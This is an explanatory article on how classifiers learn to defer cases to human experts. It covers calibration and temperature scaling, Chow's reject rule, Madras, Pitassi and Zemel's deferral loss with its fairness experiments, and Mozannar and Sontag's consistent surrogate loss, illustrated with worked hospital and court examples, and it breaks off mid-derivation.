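# How classifiers learn to defer to human experts, case by case and by cluster

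## Classifiers, confidence and the option not to answer

Learning to defer is an area of machine learning that studies how to divide cases between a model and a human expert. The model is a classifier, which assigns an input such as a photograph, a loan application or a medical scan to one of a fixed set of classes. The expert can do the same task. For each new case, a rejector decides whether to use the classifier's answer or hand the case to the expert, which is called a deferral. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives content moderation as a common example, in which a model detects the posts that plainly break a platform's rules and people judge the ambiguous ones.

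Research on learning to defer builds on the older and simpler problem of deciding when a classifier should give no answer. Engineers faced this problem in the 1950s when they designed machines to read printed characters. The classical solution depends on the probabilities that the classifier assigns to its answers, and on whether those probabilities are reliable.

### What the top probability means

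Take an imaginary hospital that sorts chest scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". Either a classifier or a radiologist can read each scan. The classifier is a neural network, and its last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

If a scan gets a score of 3 for "tumour" and 1 for "no tumour", the scores convert to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier picks the class with the larger probability, and that probability usually also serves as a measure of confidence. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), a survey of models that can abstain or defer, lists this probability as a widely used way to decide whether to accept a prediction.

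Softmax only guarantees that the numbers are positive and add up to one. Only measurement can show whether 88 of every 100 scans with a top probability of 0.88 turn out as predicted. A classifier is calibrated if, at every level of probability, its predictions are correct as often as that probability implies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines the term with the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

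Calibration differs from accuracy. If one scan in ten shows a tumour, a classifier that gave every scan a 0.9 probability of "no tumour" would be perfectly calibrated but useless for detecting tumours.

### Measuring and correcting miscalibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Sort the predictions into bins by top probability, find the gap between mean top probability and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. Suppose the hospital checks 1,000 scans against biopsy results:

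| Top probability | Scans | Mean top probability | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.024 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.824 | 0.762 | | **0.062** |

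The expected calibration error is 6.2%. The formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so the total doesn't show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident. *V-ECE* (2026) therefore splits calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts. Here all of the error is overconfidence, because the mean top probability exceeds the share correct in every bin.

An error of this size is common for an uncorrected network. Guo and colleagues measured image and text classifiers, using 15 bins, and typically found calibration errors between 4% and 10%. One 110-layer network, trained to sort small pictures into 100 classes, reached 16.53%. They traced the overconfidence partly to training. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. In one run, this stage cut the test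 error from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities less well calibrated.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 draws the probabilities together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. The order of the scores stays the same, so the classifier's answers and accuracy do not change. Engineers choose T on a fresh set of labelled cases by minimising the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction with thousands of parameters, overfitted the same data and raised the error to 25.49%.

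A temperature of 1.5 works well for the hospital. If every scan had its bin's mean probability, the five values 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.96 would become 0.53, 0.60, 0.68, 0.76 and 0.89. These nearly match the share of correct predictions in each bin, and the calibration error falls to about 0.5%.

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) say that temperature scaling is still the most popular calibration method and trace it to a statistical test that Cox published in 1958. They prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the scores that never changes a classifier's answers. They also show that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration cases, the best-fitting temperature is zero and every top probability goes to 1. This can easily happen when the calibration set is small, which makes it a hazard for group-wise calibration, where each cluster of similar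 cases gets its own correction. Accuracy and calibration can also deteriorate when the incoming cases differ from the training data, as both did in a large 2019 comparison cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

### Calibrated overall, wrong in each group

Good overall calibration can hide large calibration errors within groups. Suppose the corrected classifier gives 200 scans a top probability of 0.80 and is right on 160 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated on the full set. Half of the scans came from a portable bedside machine and half from the fixed scanner in the radiology department. The classifier was right on 70 of the 100 bedside scans and 90 of the 100 fixed-scanner scans. It is overconfident by ten percentage points on the first group and underconfident by ten on the second, and the errors cancel. No single temperature can correct both groups,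 because any T that lowers 0.80 towards 0.70 for the bedside scans also lowers it for the fixed-scanner scans, where it should rise.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built an artificial case of this kind with 10,000 points in three clusters. In one cluster the model's probabilities were correct. In the other two they shifted the true log-odds of the positive class down or up by 1, so where the model gave a probability of 0.80, the true probability was about 0.60 in one cluster and 0.92 in the other. A plot of accuracy against confidence for all the points looked almost perfect. The same pattern was common in the predictions of twelve language models on four benchmarks, though some models erred in much the same direction across a whole benchmark. Where the pattern was pronounced, a correction that varied with the input reduced the error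 in regions where temperature scaling was less effective.

This matters even when the classifier errs in the same direction for every group. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports results for XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, with survey respondents grouped by ethnicity and education. XGBoost was overconfident in every group, by 1.7 to 11.6 percentage points. Its average confidence was 0.56 in two of the groups, but it was right 54% of the time in one and 48% in the other.

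Calibration always depends on how the cases are grouped. Nalisnick and colleagues define a classifier as calibrated if, within each group, the probability it gives to a class equals the frequency of that class. If all scans are in one group, a classifier that always reports the base rate is calibrated. Finer groups make the condition harder to meet, and when every distinct input is its own group, only the best possible predictor from those inputs meets it.

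### Chow's rule

The rule for when to give no answer comes from C. K. Chow, who derived it in 1957 for character recognition. In his 1970 paper on the rule, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), rejected characters go to "rescan or manual inspection".

Let a correct answer cost 0, an error cost 1 and declining to answer cost c. If the top probability p is accurate, answering goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Declining costs c whatever happens. Declining is therefore cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, that is, when

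$$p < 1 - c.$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a rejection cost c = 0.2, where the classifier answers only when its top probability is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, answering and declining have the same expected loss. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the classifier would never decline if c were 0.5 or more.

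Chow also showed that c is the marginal rate at which errors fall as rejections rise. The classifier is wrong on one in five cases at the threshold of 0.8, so declining another hundred of them prevents about 20 errors but loses about 80 correct answers. The trade-off is better for the least certain cases and gets steadily worse as the classifier declines more.

On the hospital's 1,000 scans, answering everything costs 238, one for each error. If the classifier applies the rule to the raw probabilities, it declines the 400 scans below 0.8, at a cost of 80, and makes 88 errors on the rest, for a total of 168. If each scan's corrected probability is again taken to be its bin's mean, the 200 scans in the 0.8–0.9 bin drop to 0.76 and the classifier declines those too, which lowers the total to 160. The saving is modest and comes entirely from that bin. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that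 the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability lies, so the decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96.

Probability errors that do cross the threshold increase the loss, and they can occur even when the overall calibration score is good. In the earlier example of 200 scans at 0.80, with c still at 0.2, answering all of them or declining all of them gives a loss of 40. Declining only the bedside scans reduces the loss to 30, with 20 from declining and 10 from errors on the other scans. The top probability alone cannot separate the two groups. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) argues more generally that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds related to the classes.

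In medicine, some errors are clearly worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a rule that works for any table of costs. The classifier should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, and decline if even that cost is higher than c. Suppose a missed tumour costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. If a scan has a 0.05 probability of tumour, clearing it has an expected cost of 0.5 and raising the alarm has an expected cost of 0.95. With c = 0.2, the classifier should decline, even though its most probable answer, no tumour, has a probability of 0.95.

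The value of c is hard to set, and Ruggieri and Pugnana note that it depends heavily on context. A hospital may find it easier to cap the error rate among answered cases, or to fix the share of cases the classifier must answer. Franc and colleagues proved that both alternatives lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on expected cost, and differ only in where the threshold falls.

### Who receives the case

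Chow's rule doesn't account for the person who reads the scan next. The cost c is the same for every case, as if that person were equally good at all of them. Suppose the classifier declines a scan because its confidence is only 0.75. If the radiologist reads scans of that kind correctly 95% of the time, the hospital gains. If the radiologist is right only 65% of the time, the hospital gets a less reliable answer and also pays for the radiologist's time.

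Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) make this objection in *Predict Responsibly*, using the example of a model that detects melanoma. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment and passes them to a doctor, but the doctor may be even worse at them, in which case the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Rejection learning trains classifiers that may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. They call it "inherently nonadaptive" and treat it as a special case of learning to defer, in which the next decision-maker's loss is constant.

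Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish three basic ways for people and classifiers to work together, of which only the third involves handing cases over. In AI assistance, the radiologist reads every scan with the model's output on the screen and makes every decision. Better calibration does not necessarily help here. In one of the user studies they review, people tended to do better when the displayed confidences were skewed. In combination, the radiologist and the model each give an answer, and a formula or another model merges the two. Astronomers have identified images of supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. In delegation, each scan goes either to the model or to the radiologist, whose answer is final.

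Of these arrangements, only delegation lets the radiologist leave some scans unread. Learning to defer, the main subject here, is a form of delegation. Later sections examine partial deferral, which lies between delegation and combination. In partial deferral, the expert is available only for chosen clusters of cases, or gives an answer that the system weighs against the model's probabilities.

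## Learning to defer as Madras, Pitassi and Zemel defined it

Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty of rejection learning with the expert's own loss on each case, so the penalty for deferring is higher where the expert tends to be wrong. They call such a system adaptive because the division of cases depends on the person who receives them. They posted a first version in November 2017 with the subtitle *Increasing Fairness by Learning To Defer*, and added accuracy to the subtitle of the final paper, published at the NeurIPS conference in December 2018. Fairness remained a large part of the work, and they wanted to know whether a classifier working ahead of a biased judge could make the joint decisions fairer as well as more accurate.

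### The classifier, the expert and the switch

Each case has features X, which both the classifier and the expert can use, and a true label Y, which is 0 or 1. The expert also has side information Z. In the imaginary hospital, X is the scan, Y records whether there is a tumour, and Z might be a medical history that only the radiologist can read. The system has three parts:

- the classifier f(X), which gives a probability that Y = 1;
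- the expert h(X, Z), who gives another such probability;
- the switch s = g(X), which is 0 if the classifier's answer stands and 1 if the system defers.

The function g is the rejector. The output of the whole system is

$$\hat{Y} = (1 - s)\, f(X) + s\, h(X, Z).$$

Training can change f and g but not h. Madras and colleagues treat the expert as a fixed black box, which could be a person or another company's software. The rejector has to decide whether to defer before the expert looks at the case and without access to Z.

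The setup also assumes that people accept the classifier's answer whenever it gives one, so it does not describe a judge who sometimes overrules a risk score. Practical uses that fit the setup include flagging difficult cases for review, narrowing a large pool of applications, and auditing an expert whose decisions may be faulty.

### A loss for the whole system

The loss on a single answer is its cross-entropy, which for two classes is

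$$\ell(Y, p) = -Y \ln p - (1 - Y) \ln (1 - p).$$

The system pays the classifier's loss on the cases it keeps. On the cases it defers, it pays the expert's loss plus a deferral cost γ, which can stand for the expert's time:

$$L_{\text{defer}} = \sum_i \Big[ (1 - s_i)\, \ell\big(Y_i, f(X_i)\big) + s_i \Big( \ell\big(Y_i, h(X_i, Z_i)\big) + \gamma \Big) \Big].$$

Madras and colleagues write ℓ as a log-probability, which is negative, and put a minus sign in front of the whole sum. If their signs are taken literally, a positive γ rewards deferring. The formula above uses positive losses instead.

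Apart from γ, the loss follows from maximum likelihood. The probability the system gives all the true labels is a product, with one factor from f for each case it keeps and one from h for each case it defers. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum above without γ. Minimising it therefore fits the whole system's probabilities, whether from f or h, to the true labels.

Three scans show how the loss works, with γ = 0.1:

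| True label | Classifier's probability of tumour | Radiologist's probability of tumour | Loss if kept | Loss if deferred | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.21 | Defer |
| Tumour | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.30 | Keep |
| No tumour | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.12 | Keep |

Choosing the option with the lower loss for each scan gives a total loss of 0.82, compared with 1.13 if the classifier answered everything and 1.63 if the radiologist did. The classifier is equally uncertain about the first two scans, yet only one of them should go to the radiologist. On the third scan, the radiologist gives the better probability, but the improvement is smaller than the penalty for deferring.

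These choices use the true label and the radiologist's answer, and neither is available when a new scan arrives. The rejector can only use past cases to learn which scans the radiologist is likely to read better than the classifier. Each training record must therefore contain the features, the true label and the expert's decision.

The design resembles a mixture of experts, a method from 1991 in which a gate divides the inputs among several models that train together and specialise. Here the two members are the classifier and the human expert, and only the classifier can adjust. The loss excludes the classifier's errors on deferred cases, so it can specialise in the cases it keeps.

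### Rejection learning as a special case

Madras and colleagues prove that their loss contains rejection learning. The rejection loss has a constant where the deferral loss has the expert's loss:

$$L_{\text{reject}} = \sum_i \Big[ (1 - s_i)\, \ell\big(Y_i, f(X_i)\big) + s_i\, \gamma_{\text{reject}} \Big].$$

Suppose the expert has the same loss α on every case. Substituting α into the deferral loss, with deferral cost γ_defer, gives

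$$L_{\text{defer}} = \sum_i \Big[ (1 - s_i)\, \ell\big(Y_i, f(X_i)\big) + s_i\, (\alpha + \gamma_{\text{defer}}) \Big].$$

The two expressions are identical if γ_reject = α + γ_defer. For any rejection penalty, setting γ_defer = γ_reject − α therefore gives a deferral problem with exactly the same solutions, which completes the proof. If the expert is always right, α = 0 and the rejection penalty equals γ_defer, the penalty for asking the expert. Madras and colleagues also confirmed experimentally that the equivalence holds for such an expert when the loss includes a fairness term.

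A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Madras and colleagues noticed that the theorem depends on a term, γ_defer, that is missing from the loss as first defined. Without that term, the two problems coincide only if α equals the rejection penalty. The reviewer accepted the main point, that each rejection penalty corresponds to an expert with constant loss.

The condition can be loosened slightly to let the expert's loss vary from case to case, provided its average is the same for every value of X. A radiologist who misreads 5% of every kind of scan meets this looser condition. If each error adds 1 to the loss and each reading adds 0.15, deferring has an expected loss of 0.20 on every scan, so Chow's rule with c = 0.2 is correct. The rule is no longer correct once the radiologist's error rate depends on the kind of scan.

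### Why uncertainty is a poor reason to defer

The melanoma example in Madras and colleagues has no numbers, but invented ones make the argument easier to follow. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 skin lesions of three kinds, and the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on each kind:

| Kind of lesion | Cases | Classifier's errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented | 800 | 40 | 64 |
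| Unpigmented | 100 | 30 | 40 |
| Under a nail | 100 | 15 | 4 |

The classifier alone makes 85 errors and the doctor alone makes 108. With a rejection penalty of 0.2, rejection learning sends the doctor the unpigmented lesions, where the classifier is wrong 30% of the time. The doctor is wrong even more often on these, so the total rises to 95 errors. Lowering the penalty to 0.1 also sends the doctor the lesions under nails, and the total falls to 84. The best division sends the doctor only the lesions under nails, for a total of 74 errors. No rejection penalty can produce this division, because the classifier is always less certain about the unpigmented lesions, so rejection learning sends those to the doctor first.

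Madras and colleagues also describe the opposite case. If the doctor knows some illnesses especially well, the system should defer on them more often than the classifier's uncertainty alone would justify.

The argument extends to fairness. If the doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased classifier should defer less often on that group. If side information helps the doctor with one group but confuses the doctor with another, the system should defer mostly on the group that benefits. A classifier that is fair when tested alone can still make the system unfair if it sends the wrong people to a biased expert. Madras and colleagues conclude that designers should train and evaluate the whole pipeline.

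### Thresholds and a trained gate

The simpler of their two rejectors applies two thresholds to the score of an existing classifier. The system answers 0 if the score is at or below t₀, answers 1 if it is at or above t₁, and defers if it is in between. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, for example, a scan that scores 0.45 goes to the radiologist. The designer fits the thresholds after training the classifier, and the method works with any classifier whose output is between 0 and 1.

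This is learning to defer because the thresholds are chosen to minimise the loss of the whole system. For a calibrated classifier with equal error costs, Chow's rule always gives a band centred on 0.5. Fitting the thresholds to the expert can move the band. If the radiologist is very good at ruling out suspected tumours but often misses faint ones, a band from 0.45 to 0.9 may work better.

Thresholds cannot adapt to an expert who is weak in one subgroup, because they depend only on the score. Suppose 200 defendants have the same score, half of them older and half younger. The classifier makes 30 errors in each half, while a judge would make 10 on the older defendants and 40 on the younger ones. The classifier would make 60 errors if it decided every case, and the judge would make 50. Deferring only the older defendants to the judge would reduce the total to 40, but a threshold cannot do this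 because it treats everyone with the same score alike. The score may well reflect age, but a defendant's age cannot be recovered from the score alone.

The second rejector is a neural network that takes both X and the classifier's prediction as inputs. Its output π is the probability of deferring. During training the switch is random, with s = 1 with probability π, and the objective is the average loss over these draws. For one case that average is

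$$(1 - \pi)\, \ell\big(Y, f(X)\big) + \pi \Big( \ell\big(Y, h(X, Z)\big) + \gamma \Big).$$

The slope of this expression with respect to π is the expert's loss plus γ minus the classifier's loss. Gradient descent therefore raises π where deferring gives the lower loss, counting γ, and lowers it where keeping the case does. The first of the three scans above has a slope of about −0.31, so π rises, and the second has a slope of about +0.79, so π falls. Over thousands of cases, these updates train π to estimate where the expert does better. After training, the system defers whenever π is above 0.5.

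Madras and colleagues estimate the average by drawing s once per training case. A draw that is either 0 or 1 poses a problem for gradient descent, because a small change in π usually leaves the draw unchanged and so gives no slope to follow. They solve it with the Concrete relaxation, which Maddison, Mnih and Teh introduced in 2016. It replaces the hard draw with a number between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{s} = \sigma\!\left( \frac{1}{\lambda} \left[ \ln \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} + \ln \frac{u}{1 - u} \right] \right), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}},$$

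where u is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 and λ is a temperature. All the randomness is in u, so the result changes smoothly with π and has a usable slope. With π = 0.7 and u = 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.71 and a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.99. As λ approaches zero the result approaches a hard 0 or 1, and it comes out as 1 with probability π.

The gate takes the classifier's prediction as an input, so training could distort that prediction into a signal for the gate and make it less useful as a probability. Madras and colleagues found it helpful to block the gradient along this path, so that the classifier remains a good predictor by itself. They also tried a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions. Later theoretical work found that the mixture loss is not consistent, meaning that minimising it need not give the optimal deferral rule.

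### The fairness term

For fairness they chose equalized odds, which requires two groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Let A be the group, coded 0 or 1. The gap between the groups among people whose true label is i is

$$D_i = \Big| P(\hat{Y} \neq i \mid A = 0, Y = i) - P(\hat{Y} \neq i \mid A = 1, Y = i) \Big|,$$

and the fairness term is the mean of the two gaps, D = ½(D₀ + D₁). Madras and colleagues call this disparate impact. They add it to the system loss with a weight α_fair, which sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a smaller gap.

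COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, is a real example. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared its scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool rated 44.85% of black defendants and 23.45% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 27.99% of black defendants and 47.72% of white defendants as low risk. The gaps are 21.4 and 19.7 percentage points, so D is about 0.21.

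To adapt the measure D to deferral, Madras and colleagues compute it from the output of the whole system, so a biased expert's decisions count whenever the system defers. They also treat each output p as the probability of deciding 1, because a count of hard decisions would give gradient descent no slope to follow. The designer must know each person's group to compute D.

### Experts simulated from court and insurance records

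Madras and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. On the COMPAS data, which ProPublica had collected, they trained classifiers to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. On Heritage Health, a dataset from a prediction contest on the website Kaggle, the task was to predict whether a patient's Charlson Index, a measure of coexisting illnesses, was above zero.

Records of real human decisions were hard to obtain, so they simulated the expert with a second neural network of the same two-layer design. They gave this network one fact about each case that the classifier lacked. Madras and colleagues report these details:

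| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 7,718 | 46,769 |
| Test cases | 3,309 | 20,044 |
| Expert's extra fact | Whether the defendant reoffended violently | The patient's primary condition group |
| Classifier's error rate | 29% | 21% |
| Expert's error rate | 24% | 16% |
| Sensitive attribute | Race | Age |

The accurate expert in this table ignores fairness. To simulate a biased expert, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained one with α_fair set to −0.1, a negative weight that rewards a gap between the groups instead of penalising it. They then froze that expert and trained the deferral system to work with it.

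To simulate an inconsistent expert, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel flipped its answers with 30% probability in one subgroup, which was people below the mean age on COMPAS and men on Heritage Health. If the COMPAS expert starts with a 24% error rate among younger defendants, flipping raises it to about 40%, since 0.7 × 24% + 0.3 × 76% = 39.6%. If about half the defendants are in that subgroup, the expert's overall error rate is about 32%, which is worse than the classifier's 29%. The same arithmetic gives the Heritage Health expert an overall error rate of about 26%, compared with 21% for the classifier.

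Madras and colleagues compared learning to defer with a classifier trained only for accuracy and with a rejection-learning system that sent the same expert the cases it declined. For the accurate expert, they also included a classifier trained for both accuracy and fairness. They varied γ and α_fair, ran most settings five times and plotted the median result on cases held out from training.

### What the experiments found

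On COMPAS, with the accurate expert, learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and disparate impact than rejection learning did. Rejection learning beat the classifiers working alone because it gained some of the expert's accuracy. When Madras and colleagues broke the results down by deferral rate, most of the benefit came from the classifier adding fairness, which the expert ignored. These results use thresholds rather than the trained gate, because the two performed similarly with accurate experts.

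The advantage held with the biased expert. The system deferred at different rates for the two racial groups, which offset some of the expert's bias. It also adjusted how much it deferred overall.

The inconsistent expert is the most informative test because that expert is less accurate than the classifier, so a designer might reasonably leave such a person out. For this test, Madras and colleagues used the trained gate, which can respond to age or sex directly. Learning to defer was more accurate than learning to reject at every deferral rate. Its accuracy peaked at an intermediate deferral rate, and the best versions outperformed both the expert and the classifier, a result called complementarity. Rejection learning did not achieve this, although it could call on the same expert.

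Deferral rates within the subgroups explain the difference. A system that ignored where the expert was less accurate, and was equally uncertain about both subgroups, would defer the same share of each. Learning to defer sent the expert a larger share of older COMPAS defendants than younger ones, and a larger share of women than men on Heritage Health. In both datasets it deferred more on the subgroup where the expert's answers had no added noise, and this tendency was stronger than in rejection learning. Madras and colleagues plot these rates as curves and don't give a single summary figure.

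Rejection learning also treated the COMPAS subgroups somewhat differently. A reviewer of Madras and colleagues noticed that it tended to defer slightly less on the reliable group and asked whether this came from the data. That is plausible, since rejection learning uses no information about the expert and can respond only to differences in the classifier's own uncertainty.

To check whether the gain in accuracy came at the expense of some groups, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel divided the test cases into four subgroups and recorded the lowest subgroup accuracy. The subgroups combined race with age on COMPAS, and age with sex on Heritage Health. For any given minimum subgroup accuracy, learning to defer had the higher overall accuracy, and the most accurate deferring systems also had the highest minimum.

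The same reviewer questioned whether this counts as fairness. If two systems have the same minimum subgroup accuracy but one has higher overall accuracy, its other subgroups must be doing better, so errors may be spread less evenly. The objection is sound if fairness means equal accuracy. It is weaker if the aim is to help the worst-served subgroup, because that subgroup also did best under the most accurate deferring systems.

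### How far the evidence reaches

All the expert decisions in these experiments were simulated. One reviewer of Madras and colleagues thought simulation was enough to demonstrate the idea, while another called the scenarios "rather simplistic". The inconsistent expert has noise added to its decisions only for one group, defined by a single feature (age or sex). The noise is equally strong for everyone in the group, and the rejector receives the feature as an input. The rejector learned this pattern from 7,718 training cases on COMPAS and 46,769 on Heritage Health. A real doctor's weak spots may be harder to describe, may shift with fatigue or experience, and may depend on information missing from X. A hospital might also have only a few hundred recorded decisions for each doctor.

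On COMPAS, the expert is also told whether the defendant reoffended violently, which sometimes gives away the label. The label is general recidivism, which includes both violent and non-violent offences, as Barenstein (2019) explains in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. Anyone who reoffended violently therefore has a positive label. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the expert "knows the correct answer" in such cases. They intended the extra fact to represent an expert who is better informed about part of the population, but no judge could know it when deciding on bail, because it comes from the defendant's future.

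This leak probably accounts for nearly all of the expert's advantage, because the simulated expert and the classifier are networks of the same design with otherwise similar information. For a defendant who did not reoffend violently, the extra fact only rules out one way of reoffending. The expert's lead of five percentage points would be about 165 of the 3,309 test cases, and most of those must be violent reoffenders whom the classifier had misjudged. Real side information, such as a conversation with the defendant, would be less reliable and could also mislead the expert.

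The leak exaggerates how much a system can gain by consulting an expert, so the improvement over the classifier alone is little evidence of what would happen in real courts. However, learning to defer and rejection learning used the same expert, so the leak does not by itself explain why one beat the other.

On Heritage Health the extra fact is less decisive, since the expert still erred on 16% of cases. It may still be close to the label, because the Charlson Index is calculated from a patient's diagnoses. A reviewer asked how strongly the extra facts correlated with the labels, but the published paper doesn't report this correlation. Another reviewer doubted that age should be a sensitive attribute when predicting illness, since it is a strong and arguably fair predictor.

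In the COMPAS experiment, an expert is counted as right when they agree with the recorded labels, but those labels have limits. Barenstein points out that the recorded recidivism rate is a re-arrest rate, which misses undetected offences and depends on how heavily the police patrol an area. ProPublica matched court records to scores by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

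Barenstein also found a serious mistake in the files that ProPublica built for studying two-year recidivism. The files included 998 reoffenders whose screening was too recent to qualify, which raised the apparent recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This mistake probably did not affect Madras and colleagues. They used 11,027 cases, and the two-year file for general recidivism has only 7,214 people, so their data must have come from the full set of 11,757. The full set has a different weakness, because ProPublica followed everyone until about April 1, 2016, regardless of when they were screened. That is 39 months for a person screened at the start of 2013 but only 15 months for one screened at the end of 2014. Some people may be labeled as not having reoffended only because they had less time to do so.

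The comparison with rejection learning was also uneven, because only the deferring system trained on the expert's decisions. The rejecting system trained with a fixed penalty instead. A reviewer of Madras and colleagues argued that the advantage was therefore unsurprising, and that the useful question was whether it justified the cost of collecting the extra data. Collecting it could be expensive, since each expert has particular habits and the method needs both the true label and the expert's decision for the same cases.

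Madras and colleagues reply that a designer could pool decisions from many experts, perhaps through crowdsourcing. They cite research on common tendencies in human decisions and suggest that a system trained on one group might work with people whose decisions were not in its training data. The reviewer found this practical enough to raise the paper's score. The experiments do not test whether a system can work with new people, because each system was trained and tested with the same simulated expert.

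## The optimal deferral rule and the losses that learn it

Madras and colleagues trained their system on cross-entropy, but a hospital mainly cares how many scans the system gets wrong. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, a short rule gives the best division of cases between the classifier and the expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived this rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* and designed a training loss that recovers it.

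### The optimal rule

Let $p_y(x)$ be the true probability of class y given features x. Let M be the expert's answer and $a(x) = P(M = Y \mid X = x)$ the probability that it matches the true class Y. Asking the expert adds γ to the loss.

If the system keeps the case, it does best to answer with the most probable class, at an expected cost of $1 - \max_y p_y(x)$. If it defers, the expected cost is $1 - a(x) + \gamma$. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

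$$a(x) - \gamma > \max_y p_y(x).$$

The choice on one case does not affect any other, so a system that follows the rule everywhere has the lowest possible expected cost.

Chow's rule is the special case in which a(x) is the same everywhere. In the skin clinic example, the optimal rule defers to the doctor only on lesions under nails, and only if γ is below 0.11, which is how much more accurate the doctor is than the classifier on those lesions.

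### How an expert can beat the best possible classifier

Suppose 100 scans look identical to the classifier, and 60 of them show a tumour. No classifier can get more than 60 right, however much data it trains on. The radiologist also reads each patient's history, which is worrying in 50 cases. Of those 50 patients, 45 have a tumour, compared with 15 of the other 50. The radiologist answers "tumour" only when the history is worrying, and so gets 45 + 35 = 80 scans right. The system should defer all 100 if γ is below 0.2, even though the rejector never sees a history.

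An ideal classifier would never need to defer to an expert without side information. If the expert's answer depends only on x and chance, the expert's accuracy a(x) is an average of the class probabilities, weighted by how often the expert gives each answer. This average cannot exceed the largest class probability, which is the ideal classifier's accuracy at x. Real classifiers fall short of the ideal because they train on limited data and can represent only certain patterns, so an expert may be worth asking even when both see the same information.

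### Why training needs a surrogate

The rule depends on two unknown quantities, which the system has to learn from records. Gradient descent can't minimise an error count directly because the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so engineers minimise a smooth surrogate loss instead. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, yields the optimal rule.

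Mozannar and Sontag proved that the mixture loss from 2018 is not consistent in a version they adapted to many classes and to experts who give only an answer. If the gate defers with probability π and the classifier gives the true class probability $q_Y$, the loss on one case is

$$-(1 - \pi) \ln q_Y + \pi\, \mathbf{1}[M \neq Y],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise. The best classifier reports the true probabilities, which makes its expected loss their entropy, $-\sum_y p_y \ln p_y$. The gate then compares this entropy with the expert's error rate, when it should compare the two error rates. With two classes at 0.8 and 0.2, the classifier is wrong 20% of the time but the entropy is 0.50. The gate would hand the case to an expert who is wrong 40% of the time. Entropy is never smaller than the classifier's error rate, so with ideal training this mistake always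 leads to too much deferral.

Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, produced the opposite failure. The network eventually fitted its training pictures almost perfectly, so its training loss fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, and the gate learned never to defer.

### A loss with one extra output

Mozannar and Sontag's solution treats "defer" as one more class. The network produces K + 1 scores, and softmax turns them into $q_1, \dots, q_K$ for the classes and $q_\perp$ for deferral. The system defers if $q_\perp$ is the largest. The loss on one training case is

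$$L = -\ln q_Y - \mathbf{1}[M = Y] \ln q_\perp.$$

The first term pushes up the output for the true class. The second pushes up the defer output, but only on cases the expert got right.

To find the minimiser, fix x and average over the labels and the expert's answers:

$$-\sum_y p_y(x) \ln q_y - a(x) \ln q_\perp.$$

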